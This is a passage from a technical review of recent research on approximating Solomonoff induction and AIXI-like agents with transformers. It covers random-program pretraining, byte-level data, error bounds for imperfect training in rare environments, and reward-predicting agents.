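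Ebtekar and colleagues think there is some evidence that the most capable current AI systems roughly approximate universal induction. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects to a common argument for this view. A trained model can be turned into a family of programs that print a given text x, and the combined weight of these programs under M rises as the model's predictions improve. But that weight is only a lower limit on M(x), which also includes the weight of every other program that prints x. If M(x) is 2^(−100) and the limit rises from 2^(−1000) to 2^(−900), the model has improved a great deal, but the limit is still 800 bits below M(x). The paper grants that a network may learn a limited approximation of universal prediction, but says the training objective doesn't establish that it does.

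### Changing the weights on programs

In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) repeated the approach on a larger scale with a different source of data. He passed random characters through neural networks with random weights. The original characters are unpredictable, but the output contains patterns that another network can learn. He trained a transformer on this output and then tested it, without further training, on six simple data sets.

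The pretrained transformer predicted all six data sets better than chance. On only some of them did it beat a Markov model that predicts each character from at most the last five, which is a weak standard. Larger transformers did better. Later training on real data went faster and generalized better than training from scratch. Bloem argues that no-free-lunch theorems don't rule out such gains if a computation produced the data. His results suggest that the benefit doesn't depend on one programming language.

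Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, came closer to an experiment that changes only the prior. They trained two transformers together from random starting weights. A generator writes programs in a small universal language, and a learner predicts the bytes those programs print. The generator earns more reward when the changes a program would make to the learner more closely match the direction of the learner's progress so far. Rewarding programs only for being hard to predict would not work, because the generator could earn that reward by writing programs that print random bytes.

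The baseline learners trained on programs drawn from the same language with fixed probabilities that fall with program length, as in the universal prior. Neither they nor the learners in the two-network setup trained on natural data. On text, code, images, speech and music, the learners in the two-network setup improved predictably as computing power increased, while the baseline learners improved much more slowly. A third method, training on sequences from random grammars, helped with language-like data but less consistently with other data.

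The generator starts close to the fixed weights, is penalized for moving far from them, and never rules out a program completely. An ideal predictor's loss would therefore change by at most a constant, but the choice of programs greatly affected how much these networks gained from more computing power. This supports the critics who say constants matter in practice.

The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the weights. The generator adapts as the learner improves, so its advantage may come partly from presenting examples in a useful order. Cowsik and colleagues also used text and DNA to choose training settings for both methods, so natural data had some influence even though the networks never trained on it.

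### Bytes as a common format

These learners read all data as bytes, an alphabet of 256 symbols. This is a modest version of Hutter's general-purpose interface, since a computer can store any text, picture or recording as bytes. To test how much a common format helps, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, trained small transformers on 165 gigabytes of raw bytes from text, images, audio or combinations of these.

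One small network could learn to predict several kinds of data well, but Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues found that it generally transferred poorly to kinds of data missing from its training. A network trained on text can take the bytes of a picture as input, but it has learned little that helps to predict them. The shared format therefore lets one network replace several, but that network still needs training data of each kind.

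This seems to conflict with the broad transfer that Cowsik and colleagues report. One possible explanation is that a network trained on random programs learns general patterns such as copying and nesting, while one trained on text also learns many facts about language that are useless for pictures. The two studies also measure different things, since a learner can improve steadily on pictures and still predict them much worse than a network trained on pictures.

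Symbol size would make almost no difference to AIXI, but it matters to a transformer, which can process only a fixed number of symbols at once. The limit for Cowsik and colleagues' learner was 4,096. A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels takes 65,536 symbols as single bits, 8,192 as bytes and 4,096 as 16-bit symbols, so the whole image fits only in the last format. But the network would then have to choose among 65,536 possible symbols at each step, and most of them would appear too rarely for it to learn much about them. Language models make a similar compromise by using tokens, which are common chunks of text, often several bytes long.

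Both studies trained their networks on bytes, so they don't measure the effect of switching from bytes to tokens. They also involve no actions, so they provide no evidence on whether an agent should use a screen and mouse or call programs directly.

The theory of action codes suggests that whether clicking or typing commands is easier for an agent depends on its prior knowledge. Suppose an agent can do the same job by clicking a button that covers 2,500 of a screen's million pixels or by typing a ten-letter command. Random clicks hit the button on average once in 400 attempts, while random letters produce the command once in about 10^14, so clicking is far easier for an agent without prior knowledge. Typing becomes easier if an action model trained on computer code gives the command a probability of one in eight.

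### Small training errors in rare environments

The classical guarantees assume that the predictor is exactly the Bayesian mixture, which no trained network is. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) reports that *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) called the case of imperfect training an important open problem. Li and Teng solved part of it with a set of theorems.

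They measure the training error η as the network's expected extra loss in bits over a whole sequence, compared with the ideal mixture, when the data come from that mixture. If an environment has a prior weight of w, the network's summed squared error there is at most

1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w)

The first term grows slowly as environments become rarer, but the second grows in proportion to 1/w. The table shows the limits for η = 0.01 bits.

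| Prior weight of the environment | Limit for the ideal mixture | Limit for the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 2^(−5) | 3.5 | 5.8 |
| 2^(−10) | 6.9 | 22 |
| 2^(−20) | 14 | 11,500 |
| 2^(−30) | 21 | 11.8 million |

The large numbers reflect losses that can actually occur, not just a weakness of the proof. Suppose a certain opening has a probability of 2^(−20) under the mixture but always occurs in one rare environment. A network could predict perfectly everywhere else and guess at random for 10,485 bits after that opening. Each guess loses at most one bit, and the opening occurs in only about one in a million sequences drawn from the mixture, so the average loss stays below 0.01 bits. In the rare environment, however, the network guesses at random after the opening every time. Li and Teng prove that for the universal prior, infinitely many environments allow losses of this order.

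On average, however, the additional squared error is at most 0.69η, or 0.007 in this example, if environments occur with the probabilities the prior assigns them. A network can therefore do very well on a broad collection of tests and still fail badly on an unusual task. The theorems don't show that real networks concentrate their errors in rare environments, only that a low average loss doesn't rule this out.

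Imperfect training also makes the choice of reference machine more important. If two machines' program lengths differ by at most c bits, switching between them raises the limit on an ideal predictor's error by about 0.69c. For a trained network, Li and Teng's limit on average error under the other machine's prior contains a term that grows with 4^c · η. With η = 0.01 and c = 10, the limit on the additional error is about 7,900, compared with 7 for the ideal predictor. With c = 100, it is about 10^58. The actual error could be much lower than these limits, but the usual argument that changing machines adds only a small constant doesn't apply to networks trained on one machine's programs.

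A designer who knows which tasks matter can restore a useful guarantee by giving them a fixed share of the training data. If a family of tasks makes up a tenth of the data and η is 0.01, the network's average error on that family is at most about 3.2 higher than that of an ideal predictor built for it, however rare the family was before. This is another way to supply prior knowledge as data, but it works only for tasks the designer has thought of.

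### When the predictor guides an agent

*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) extends the analysis to agents, which add a further difficulty because their choices determine which predictions they will need. Suppose the training data come from a policy that presses button B once in 1,000 turns, and the finished agent presses B immediately. The upper limit on its error can then be 1,000 times as high as for the training policy. If the environment is also rare, its rarity can multiply that limit further.

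The rarity of the environment and the rarity of the action don't always multiply. If nothing the agent has seen before pressing B distinguishes the rare environment from common ones, the network can't make errors specific to that environment, so only the rarity of the action matters. Suwandi proves that in the worst case the two do multiply, for infinitely many computable environments under one universal prior.

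Planning can make matters worse because a planner looks for actions with high predicted rewards. If the training data contain no press of B, the training loss doesn't restrict what the network predicts about pressing it. If the network happens to predict a high reward, the agent will press B, whatever B really does. Unlike an agent with the dogmatic prior, this one finds out what B does, but the press is fatal if B isn't harmless.

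Suwandi also limits the error in a policy's predicted total reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It is at most

δ + √(0.35 · c · η)

where c says how many times as likely a situation may be under the new policy as in training, and δ is the chance of entering one that exceeds this limit. With η = 0.01, c = 10 and δ = 0.02, the error could be as much as 0.21. That is enough to reverse the choice between two policies worth 0.6 and 0.5. The many random actions of the tree agent kept such gaps small, but only a designer who knows that random actions are safe can use that method.

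The agents discussed so far predict whole percepts, including details that may have no bearing on reward. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes an agent that predicts only its future reward. For each possible action, it estimates the discounted reward it will collect over a fixed number of turns, rounded to one of a fixed number of levels. With 100 levels, the rounded reward takes less than seven bits to record, whether the observation is a board code or a photograph. The agent still uses earlier observations for its estimates, but it doesn't have to predict shadows or camera noise.

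The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and otherwise acts at random. Kim and Lee prove that, with suitable settings, it eventually gets arbitrarily close to the best value achievable from its current situation. The proof requires the agent's hypotheses to include the correct prediction of its own future reward, which depends on how it will behave. They satisfy this condition with the reflective oracle that embedded agents use, so the ideal version remains uncomputable. Like the guarantee for Thompson sampling, this one sets no limit on how long learning takes and doesn't keep the agent out of traps.
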